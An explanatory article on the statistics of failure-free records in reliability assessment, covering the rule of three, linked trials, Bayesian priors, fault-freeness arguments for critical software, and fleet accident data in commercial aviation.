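# When a record without failures is good evidence of reliability

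## What a record without failures can tell us

A surgeon has performed the same operation n times without a serious complication and wants to know how safe it is. The observed complication rate of zero is a good sign, but it doesn't mean the operation carries no risk, and it is hard to work out how low a rate the record supports. Engineers and regulators face the same problem when an aircraft type has flown for years without a fatal crash, or when a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system has worked every time so far. The problem now also arises for driverless taxis and other AI systems.

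Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the term for estimating the probability of any event that could conceivably happen but does not appear in the data. Their examples, which they take from an earlier medical paper, include a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality.

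Treating zero observed failures as zero risk is a mistake with practical consequences. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) examined well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. They calculated the highest risk of such an injury that was still plausible given the number of patients in each series. It ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

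### Terms

A *failure-free record* is a period of use in which nobody recorded a failure of the kind in question, though failures may still have happened unnoticed. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, measured in flights, hours, miles or *demands*, depending on the system. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly to avoid the failure. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Trials (single operations, flights or demands) are *independent* if the outcome of one does not change the chance of failure in another.

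The choice of unit affects how much evidence a record contains. If a reactor's emergency shutdown system has to act only three times in twenty years, its exposure is three demands, not twenty years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend using the probability of failure on demand for systems of this type. For flight-control computers, they suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, since the chance of a dangerous failure is highest at take-off and landing. A long cruise adds hours to the record but little relevant exposure.

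Reliability is also an odd property to measure. An engineer can find a part's weight or density by examining the part itself. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that reliability is the absence of something, and that it depends on the circumstances of use and on what counts as failure. The surgical series above had no cases of one catastrophic injury, but they could have included any number of infections.

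### Would an unreliable system have failed by now?

A record without failures supports reliability to the extent that an unreliable system would probably have produced a recorded failure by now. A short calculation makes this exact.

If a system fails in a fraction x of trials, its chance of getting through one trial without failing is 1 − x. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them is (1 − x)ⁿ. We can use this formula to compare how likely the observed clean record would be for a system that fails 1 time in 100 and for one that fails 1 time in 10,000.

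| Clean trials | Chance of this record if the system fails 1 time in 100 | Chance if it fails 1 time in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.95% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 145 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | about 21,000 to 1 |

After 5 clean trials, the record is almost no help in working out which system one has, because both would nearly always have produced it. After 500, it favours the better system by about 145 to 1. The worse system could still have produced it, but only with considerable luck.

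The ratio depends on which two failure rates one compares. The same 500 trials barely distinguish a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 from one that fails 1 time in a million, because their chances of a clean record are 95% and 99.95%. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence that a system is not bad but very weak evidence that it is superb. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from radiology in which such a record is easy to misread. A contrast agent that has long been in use causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on 167 patients given a new agent, none reacted. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report is barely evidence of an improvement.

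Prior beliefs also matter, because the ratio only multiplies the prior odds. An assessor who initially thought the worse system in the table was a thousand times more likely than the better one should still think it about seven times more likely after 500 clean trials.

### Four conditions

The calculation assumed that there were many trials, that each had its own separate chance of failure, that the failure rate stayed constant, and that any failure would have appeared in the record. When these four conditions hold, a record without failures is strong evidence of reliability.

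1. **Large independent exposure.** If the trials are few, or so closely linked that they amount to few, an unreliable system has had little opportunity to fail.
2. **Stable design and use.** If the system or its work has changed, the successes belong to something other than the system whose reliability is at issue.
3. **Reporting that would catch failures.** If people miss failures or do not write them down, the record stays clean whatever the true rate.
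4. **Understood causes of failure.** If nobody knows how the system fails, nobody can tell whether a slow mechanism, such as a growing crack, has simply not had time to act.

Linked trials are the least obvious of these hazards. In the extreme case, one hidden circumstance determines the outcome of every trial, so 500 successes are no more evidence than one. Milder links are common. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list several ways in which software failures cluster: inputs move into a region that the program handles badly and stay there, a first error corrupts the program's internal state, or the surroundings grow steadily more stressful, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

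Salako and Zhao also find that a long clean run can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In their example, the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and hopes to show that it fails at most once in 10,000, but has some suspicion that the trials are not independent. Confidence rises with the first clean trials and later falls, because even a good system should fail sometimes. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million without a failure. If it does complete a million, other explanations become more plausible, such as that the test cases were too easy or that the testers could not recognise a failure. Confidence falls only if the assessor has ruled out the possibility that the system is free of faults. When a system is simple enough that it may have none, they find that further clean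 trials never reduce confidence.

The European rocket Ariane 5 is the standard cautionary case for a change of use. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, recount how its engineers reused a complete subsystem from Ariane 4, including the software, and reduced testing because of its good history. Ariane 4 flew 116 missions in total and lost three, none because of this subsystem. Ariane 5 flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration. On its test flight in June 1996, that acceleration produced a value the software could not convert, and both the main and back-up computers crashed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units or backups fail together. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because that rocket's flight path did not produce such values.

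An old record can still be useful evidence after something changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to calculate how useful. In their constructed example, a driverless car with a clean record from winter driving starts to drive in the same city in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and the calculation assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that fit this and the assessor's other stated views. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. That ratio applies only to this example. More generally, the benefit of additional winter driving levels off, because it does not resolve the remaining doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

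Poor reporting weakens the evidence from a clean record without changing how the record looks. Suppose that people notice and record only one failure in ten in the earlier example of 500 trials. A system that fails 1 time in 100 now yields a recorded failure 1 time in 1,000, so its chance of a clean record rises from 0.7% to 61%. The ratio in favour of the better system falls from 145 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. There is some reason to worry about this in surgery, where Martin, Brennan and Jaques (2002), in *Quality of Complication Reporting in the Surgical Literature*, describe inconsistent reporting of complications as common.

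Sometimes even a careful observer cannot tell from the outcome whether the system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. To classify the intervention, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and that reconstruction depends on a model.

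A fleet can accumulate many operating hours without any machine running long enough to reveal a slow failure. A thousand machines that have each run for one year supply a thousand machine-years, the same total as a hundred machines that have each run for ten. If wear or fatigue causes failures only after year five, the younger fleet has had no exposure to them. Schäbe and Braband show that the usual statistical model for service records assumes a constant failure rate, which excludes ageing. An assessor who adds up hours across a young fleet therefore needs independent grounds, based on knowledge of how the parts fail, for thinking that age is harmless.

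### Exposure to the demand that matters

An automatic landing system's record of a million safe landings in calm air is almost no evidence of how it will cope with a strong crosswind. A system that is hopeless in crosswinds would be just as likely to have that record as one that is excellent in them.

Real records usually cover a mixture of conditions. Suppose that one landing in 10,000 took place in a strong crosswind. The sample for judging reliability in strong crosswinds is then about 100 landings, not a million, and a system that fails in 1 out of 100 such landings had a 37% chance of getting through them all without a failure. The full million is still the right sample for predicting the overall rate of landing failures, but only if the proportion of crosswind landings stays the same, which it would not if the airline added a route to an exposed coastal airport.

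The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Using rough assumptions about its use, Schäbe and Braband arrive at a figure equivalent to about 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One of the faults responsible had been in the software from the start. It took effect only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Many of the early treatments presumably never met these conditions. As the staff became more skilled, the conditions occurred more often, even though nobody had altered the machine.

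Faults triggered only by an unusual combination of events can stay hidden for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single installation watched for ten years has a 0.2% chance of revealing any given fault of this kind. The main advantage of having many identical copies in service is that together they can reveal such a fault much sooner. A thousand installations watched for ten years would reveal it about twice on average, if they run the same software on the same kind of work.

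### Has been safe, will be safe

If the reporting was good, a record without failures can show that a system has been safe, even if the system was unreliable and lucky. Predicting that it will be safe also requires assuming that the future will resemble the past in the respects that affect failure. Downer mentions the infantry rifles that American soldiers carried to Vietnam. The army had reliability data for them, but the humidity and changed habits of discipline undermined much of it.

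Even when nothing changes, a record without failures supports only a modest forecast. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 1 in 2, and the chance of another 10,000 is 1 in 11.

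An observer with relevant knowledge can estimate the risk better. For the contrast agent, someone who initially treated every reaction rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the next patient's risk at about 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, since it implies a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react. They start with the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, allow a wide margin around it, and arrive at a risk of about 0.02% for the next patient. Both calculations use the same 167 patients, so the difference, a factor of more than 25, comes entirely from what each observer assumed before the first patient received the drug.

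## The statistics of zero failures: how much use a claim needs

The two estimates for the contrast agent differed because the observers started with different beliefs. An assessor who wants to leave such beliefs out can ask only how high the failure rate could be before a record this clean would be surprising.

### The rule of three

By convention, a surprise here means an outcome with only a 5% chance of occurring. Let p be the chance of failure in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the rate we want is the p that satisfies

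(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). 3/n is the upper bound at 95% confidence, so after 300 operations without a complication, the bound is 1 in 100. The approximation is fair even at 20 trials, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. For a system that runs continuously, t hours without a failure give a bound of 3/t failures per hour. For the 167 patients who received the new contrast agent, the bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

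The probability that the true rate lies below a 95% confidence bound depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, but people often read it as 95%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), for example, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds. The assessor discussed earlier initially thought a failure rate of 1 in 100 was a thousand times more likely than 1 in 10,000. After 500 clean trials the 95% bound is 0.6%, yet this assessor still gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the true rate is 1%.

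### A billion hours

Ultra-high reliability means a failure rate near one per billion hours, the usual requirement for critical aircraft systems. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of use without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single unit.

A large fleet accumulates hours much faster, but still not fast enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million hours of flying. The requirement is therefore reasonable, especially as each aircraft has many critical systems. But if the whole fleet reached retirement without a single such failure, the bound would be 3 per 100 million hours, thirty times the required rate.

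In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate reliability at this level in systems that rely on complex software. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached the same view in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system that should fail once in a billion ten-hour missions and calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for its first failure. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

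They also considered whether faster tests would help. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the time saved depends on how often the real system has to respond. For a system that receives one input a day, the million years shrink to 1.3 years, because each second of testing covers ten days of real use. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed save no time.

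A tester can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but the gains shrink because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini present test data from a command-and-control system in which, after 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend of this kind to an experimental program and found that discovering the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

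Redundancy adds less reliability than multiplying failure rates suggests, because separately written programs do not fail independently. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which individually reliable programs failed together substantially more often than expected.

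Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their earlier work still held. Cheaper computing had made very large simulated test campaigns feasible, but there was still doubt about whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers were correct. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million per demand, and the one for a newer reactor design needed 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit, often quoted as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no reliability claim could be supported. They had given no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence can be collected.

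### The hours in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies the rule of three in a table. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. The table, in Annex D of Part 7, which is non-binding guidance, lists how much use without failure would qualify existing software for each level. Its figures for continuously operating systems at 95% confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, appear below beside Ladkin's.

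| Safety integrity level | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours in Annex D | Clean hours in Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 300 million |

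The two columns differ by a factor of ten because Annex D's hours support the strict end of each range and Ladkin's support the lenient end. For systems that act only on demand, Annex D lists 300 demands without a failure for the lowest level and 300,000 for the highest. A reactor shutdown system that has to act three times in twenty years would need 2,000 years of service to qualify for even the lowest level, so in practice the demands have to come from tests.

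Engineers disagree about whether anyone should use such a table. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) want to help people evaluate software statistically, but in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* they call the annex's information "sparse and sometimes misleading". Daniels and Tudor think the method makes unwarranted assumptions about software. They point out that DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, does not let safety assessors use its software levels as they use hardware failure rates.

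### Starting with no view

The previous section gave Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no initial view: after t clean hours, the chance of a further s clean hours is t/(t + s). To derive it, suppose that the observer treats every failure rate λ as equally likely at first. A system with rate λ has a chance e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. After t clean hours the observer's belief in each rate is therefore proportional to e^(−λt), and multiplying by t makes these beliefs add up to 1. The chance of s more clean hours is the average of e^(−λs) under these beliefs:

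∫₀^∞ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. So an observer who starts with no view and wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must first watch a billion hours without one. For this observer, there is also a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/t, so the usual reading of the rule of three is correct.

Littlewood and Strigini's general formula takes account of the observer's confidence before testing. In its simplest form, the chance of s more clean hours after t clean hours is (b + t)/(b + t + s), where b measures the strength of that confidence. The effect is the same as if the observer had already watched b clean hours. Suppose that someone can run 1,000 hours of tests and wants even odds of a million more clean hours. Then b has to be 999,000, so the tests contribute only a thousandth of b + t, and the observer's initial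 confidence contributes the rest.

### A system that may have no faults

Initial confidence that strong might come from the possibility that the system contains no design fault of the relevant kind, which engineers call *fault-freeness*. A fault-free system will never fail through bad design, so a 90% probability of fault-freeness gives at least a 90% chance of a lifetime of any length without such failures. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare this with the usual approach of setting an upper limit on the failure rate. For a system that will face 10,000 demands, a 90% chance of no failures requires a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance without any claim about how often a faulty version would fail.

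There is still a 10% chance that the software has faults, and a regulator will want to know how often it would fail if it does. The assessor may have no idea. *Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by updating on the record from the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor is willing to assert. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, in this case, that prior puts the whole remaining 10% on a single failure probability, q.

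Suppose that the system has handled k demands without failing. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have managed this, which is (1 − q)ᵏ. Its chance of managing 2k demands is x². The chance of k more clean demands, given the k already seen, is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

If x is 0, a faulty version would already have failed, so the system must be fault-free and the expression equals 1. If x is 1, a faulty version practically never fails, and the expression is again 1. The expression is lowest between these extremes. Setting its derivative to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x is about 0.49 and the expression equals 0.974. The chance of k more clean demands is therefore at least 97%, however often a faulty version would fail. In this worst case, a faulty version had about an even chance of failing already. If k is 1,000, such a version fails about once in 1,400 demands.

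The same calculation for other lengths of time shows how much the possibility of fault-freeness contributes.

| Future use, compared with the clean record | Chance of no failure, starting with no view | Chance of no failure, 90% fault-free and worst case otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

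Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini think this reasoning explains how airliner certification works (*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014). An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but tests before certification include only about a thousand. These are far too few to predict a lifetime without failures, but certifiers initially need confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet, and each period without failures then supports confidence in the next. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level. On this account, meeting more objectives gives certifiers more reason to believe that the software has no serious faults, but it does not demonstrate any particular failure rate.

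A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the system was not fault-free. The assessor has asserted nothing else that would rule out a very high failure rate, so the worst-case chance of future success falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly flawless system after a design failure and look for the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that an assessor can avoid this fall to zero by asserting more at the outset, for example by also stating how likely the system is to have a small but non-zero failure probability.

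### What could justify the 90%?

The clean record added only the last 7 of the 97 percentage points. The other 90 came from the claim that there were no faults, which needs separate evidence.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. The developer may have used the same process to make similar products that turned out to be fault-free. Or experience may show that the checks on the software catch such a high proportion of faults that probably none remain. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that shows how much past success this would take. If someone starts with no view about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%.

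Even eight successes are hard to establish, because success here means that the product had no serious faults, which nobody can observe directly. A product that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault that nothing has yet triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo get around this by claiming only that the earlier products had failure probabilities very close to zero, which leads to nearly the same predictions over a limited future. The new product must also be similar enough to the old ones to count as the ninth in the series, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

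Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 software systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. Researchers could also count how many such systems have been in use without failing in that way. This was a plan for research, and they acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches. Three years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had complained that the industry was not collecting some of the most useful data, such as how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false.

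A figure like 90% is therefore most plausible for a small program that does one well-understood job and whose developer has good records of similar products. Salako and Zhao allow that simple reactor protection systems might have no faults, but they don't allow this for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task.

### The dispute over priors

Statisticians and engineers disagree about how much information an assessor should put into the prior. Winkler and colleagues, who discussed the contrast agent, want assessors to use what they know, since a supposedly neutral prior can imply absurd beliefs. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts on critical software know enough to supply a complete prior. People learn to judge probabilities well if they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but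 an expert on safety software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

A prior that looks cautious can also lead to overconfidence. Take the system with a 90% probability of being fault-free, and suppose that, if it does have faults, the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, which seems very pessimistic. But such a system would fail almost at once, so a short clean run nearly rules out faults. After 1,000 clean demands, this assessor puts the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 18,000. Under the worst-case prior, the chance is about 1 in 38.

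Salako and Muhammad measure the same effect by the number of failure-free demands needed to be 99% sure that a system will handle the next 46. An assessor who initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602. A more cautious assessor agrees on how likely the failure probability is to fall within each of three ranges, but makes no assumption about its distribution inside them. Under the worst case inside each range, this assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

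Conservative methods have drawbacks too. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that pessimism can make a prediction useless, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the few beliefs the assessor states will strongly influence the result. Some engineers would rather not use probabilities for design faults at all, because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these engineers still prefer some development practices to others, and that the reason can only be that they expect those practices to lead to fewer accidents.

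The choice of prior matters most when the record is short relative to the claim. If a system has run for three billion hours without a failure, assessors with quite different priors will agree that it probably fails less than once in 100 million hours. If it has run for only 1,000 hours, their conclusions will mostly reflect what they believed before it started.

### Linked trials

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Daniels and Tudor think this is usually wrong for software and give counterexamples. One program fails when its counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535. It runs correctly 65,535 times, enough for a bound of about 1 failure in 22,000 runs, and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing until 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free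 hours over the same four years and then all fail on the same day. The additional copies provide no further evidence about this fault, because they all ran through the same dates.

There is good reason to use probabilities for design faults, because it is uncertain when the circumstances that trigger a fault will arise. This is the usual reply to people who conclude that statistics cannot apply because a program always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances. It appears in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which explains that engineers call design failures "systematic" because a fault leads to a failure whenever its triggering circumstances arise. However, uncertainty about when they will arise does not make the trials independent.

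A model that Salako and Zhao use shows how much evidence is lost when failures cluster. Let x be the proportion of trials that fail, and let r be the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. Over a long period, clusters of failures begin as often as they end, which is in a proportion x(1 − r) of trials. If failures are rare, the chance that a clean trial is followed by a failure is therefore also about x(1 − r). The chance of n clean trials in a row is then roughly (1 − x(1 − r))ⁿ, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on x of 3/(n(1 − r)).

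A record of n linked trials provides about as much evidence as n(1 − r) independent ones. If half of all failures lead straight to another, r is 0.5 and the record counts for half as many trials as it contains. If r is 0.99, failures come in clusters of 100 on average, and a million trials without a failure count for only 10,000 independent ones. At r = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the whole record counts as a single trial.

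Ladkin considers independence reasonable for some reactor protection systems, which return to the same initial state after every demand, so nothing carries over to the next. Operating systems are much harder to assess, although Annex D calls its method particularly appropriate for them. Errors can build up until a crash is inevitable, so an hour just after start-up is not equivalent to an hour just before a crash. Ladkin suggests that an assessor could count each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial. If the machines restarted once a month, 100 million hours of operation would become about 137,000 trials. The assessor would still have to show that future runs will receive the same mixture of inputs, which Ladkin considers close to infeasible.

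### When more success lowers confidence

Linked trials also explain the surprising result in the previous section, that a long clean run can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. A simplified version of Salako and Zhao's argument shows why. Suppose that an assessor wants a system that fails at most once in 10,000 trials and starts with three possibilities in mind:

- The system is good and fails independently once in 100,000 trials (75%).
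- The system is bad and fails independently once in 5,000 trials (24%).
- One hidden circumstance decides all the trials together, with a 1 in 5,000 chance that they all fail (1%).

The table shows the assessor's confidence that the system is good as clean trials accumulate. The last column gives the same calculation for an assessor who believes a good system would have no faults.

| Clean trials | Confidence if a good system fails once in 100,000 | Confidence if a good system is fault-free |
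|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 99% |
| 430,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 99% |

The first 30,000 clean trials practically rule out the bad system with independent failures. As the clean run continues, it becomes harder to explain even for the good system, which should have failed by now. The hidden circumstance explains a clean run of any length equally well, so its probability rises from the initial 1%. A fault-free system explains long clean runs just as well, so confidence in the last column does not fall. It never reaches 100% either, because no number of clean trials can distinguish a fault-free system from one whose trials all succeed or fail together.

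Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would. Isolated failures among many successes show that the trials do not all succeed or fail together, and after that, further successes can raise confidence towards certainty.

This effect should not worry most assessors. In the example, confidence does not drop below its initial 75% until about 320,000 clean trials, more than three times the good system's average interval between failures. Few records are that long relative to the claim they support.

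### How often and how bad

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures occur, but not on how much harm one could do. Three million flights without a failure give a bound of one failure per million flights. The expected toll is then at most two deaths per million flights if a failure would kill two people, and at most 200 if it would kill 200. We can't learn from the record how many people a failure would kill, because it contains no failures.

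The number of seats on an airliner gives a rough idea of the worst case, but other systems have no such obvious limit. Daniels and Tudor warn about this, citing Mandelbrot and Hudson's argument that large movements in share prices are far more common than the usual bell-shaped curve implies. If losses from failures follow a similar pattern, a single failure can cause a greater loss than all the earlier ones combined, so even a very low bound on the frequency of failures is little help in estimating the expected loss.

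Linked failures make the worst case worse. If 1,000 machines each fail on one day every four years, and the failures are independent, about five machines fail in a typical week, which a repair crew can handle. If the machines fail because of a shared fault in handling 29 February, each machine's failure rate is the same, but all 1,000 fail on the same morning.

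## Fleet records in commercial aviation

Commercial aviation has very large exposure, and several organisations count its accidents. IATA, the international trade association for airlines, recorded 38.7 million flights in 2025 and 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

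Aviation as a whole therefore has a low, measured failure rate rather than a failure-free record. IATA's figures imply about 31 fatal accidents in 172 million flights over the last five years. At the 2012–2016 rate, we would expect about 49 in that many flights, and the chance of 31 or fewer would be below 1%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck.

### What counts as an accident

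IATA counts commercial passenger and cargo flights by aircraft with a certified maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kg, and excludes executive jets, test flights and piston aircraft. It counts damage as an accident if the aircraft is beyond repair or if major structural repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. An accident is also fatal if the aircraft, a detached part or its jet blast kills someone on the ground. IATA has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so because of inflation, less serious damage now counts, and the overall accident rate has improved more than it appears.

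The two largest manufacturers publish narrower counts. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and lists three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also lists three, in 33.1 million flights. Both exclude turboprops, which made about a tenth of the flights IATA counted but had four of the eight fatal accidents. Both also exclude Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause.

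Boeing classifies only five of the 31 fatal jet accidents it lists for 2016–2025 mainly as system or component failures. The others include runway overruns, losses of control and collisions with vehicles. An airline's record is therefore evidence about its crews, the airports it uses and air traffic control as well as its aircraft.

### The long decline

*Airline safety: Still getting better?*, by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, contains the newest long-run figures. The measure is the risk of death per boarding, which Barnett (2015) explains in *World Airline Safety* as the chance that the owner of a randomly chosen used boarding pass died on that flight. This risk has roughly halved every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

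| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The average combines countries with very different risks. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022, the risk was about 1 in 80 million boardings in each of the top two tiers, and in the third it was 36.5 times as high as in the first. Sorting countries by their records can exaggerate a small gap, but it could hardly create one this large.

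Even the figure of 1 in 80 million depends heavily on one event. Of the 153 passengers who died in the top two tiers, 123 were on a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022. Without that crash, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. The number of deaths is a poor guide to risk in small groups because one crash of a large aircraft can account for most of the total.

Airbus divides jets into four generations by their cockpit and control technology, and gives each generation's fatal accident rate as a ten-year average.

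| Generation | In service from | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Boeing 727, Concorde | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Boeing 757, MD-11 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus presents this as evidence of the value of new technology. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The first two rates also come from earlier periods, when training and regulation were different, so the fall cannot be due to the aircraft alone. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both rates cover the same ten years, but the two groups may still differ in which airlines fly them and where.

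### Slices without a failure

Failure-free records in commercial aviation cover only part of the industry, such as one aircraft type, airline, region or year. IATA reports no onboard fatalities for airlines from the Middle East and North Africa since 2019. Boeing's table lists six aircraft types with no hull losses, meaning accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair: the 717, 747-8, 787, A220, A330neo and A380. The 787 is included only because the table omits the crash of Air India 171.

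The 2021–2025 average was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. By the rule of three, an airline would need 3 × 5.6 million, or about 17 million, flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as that average. At 1,000 flights a day, this would take 46 years. The airline would have replaced its aircraft and crews by then, so its early flights would be weak evidence of its current safety.

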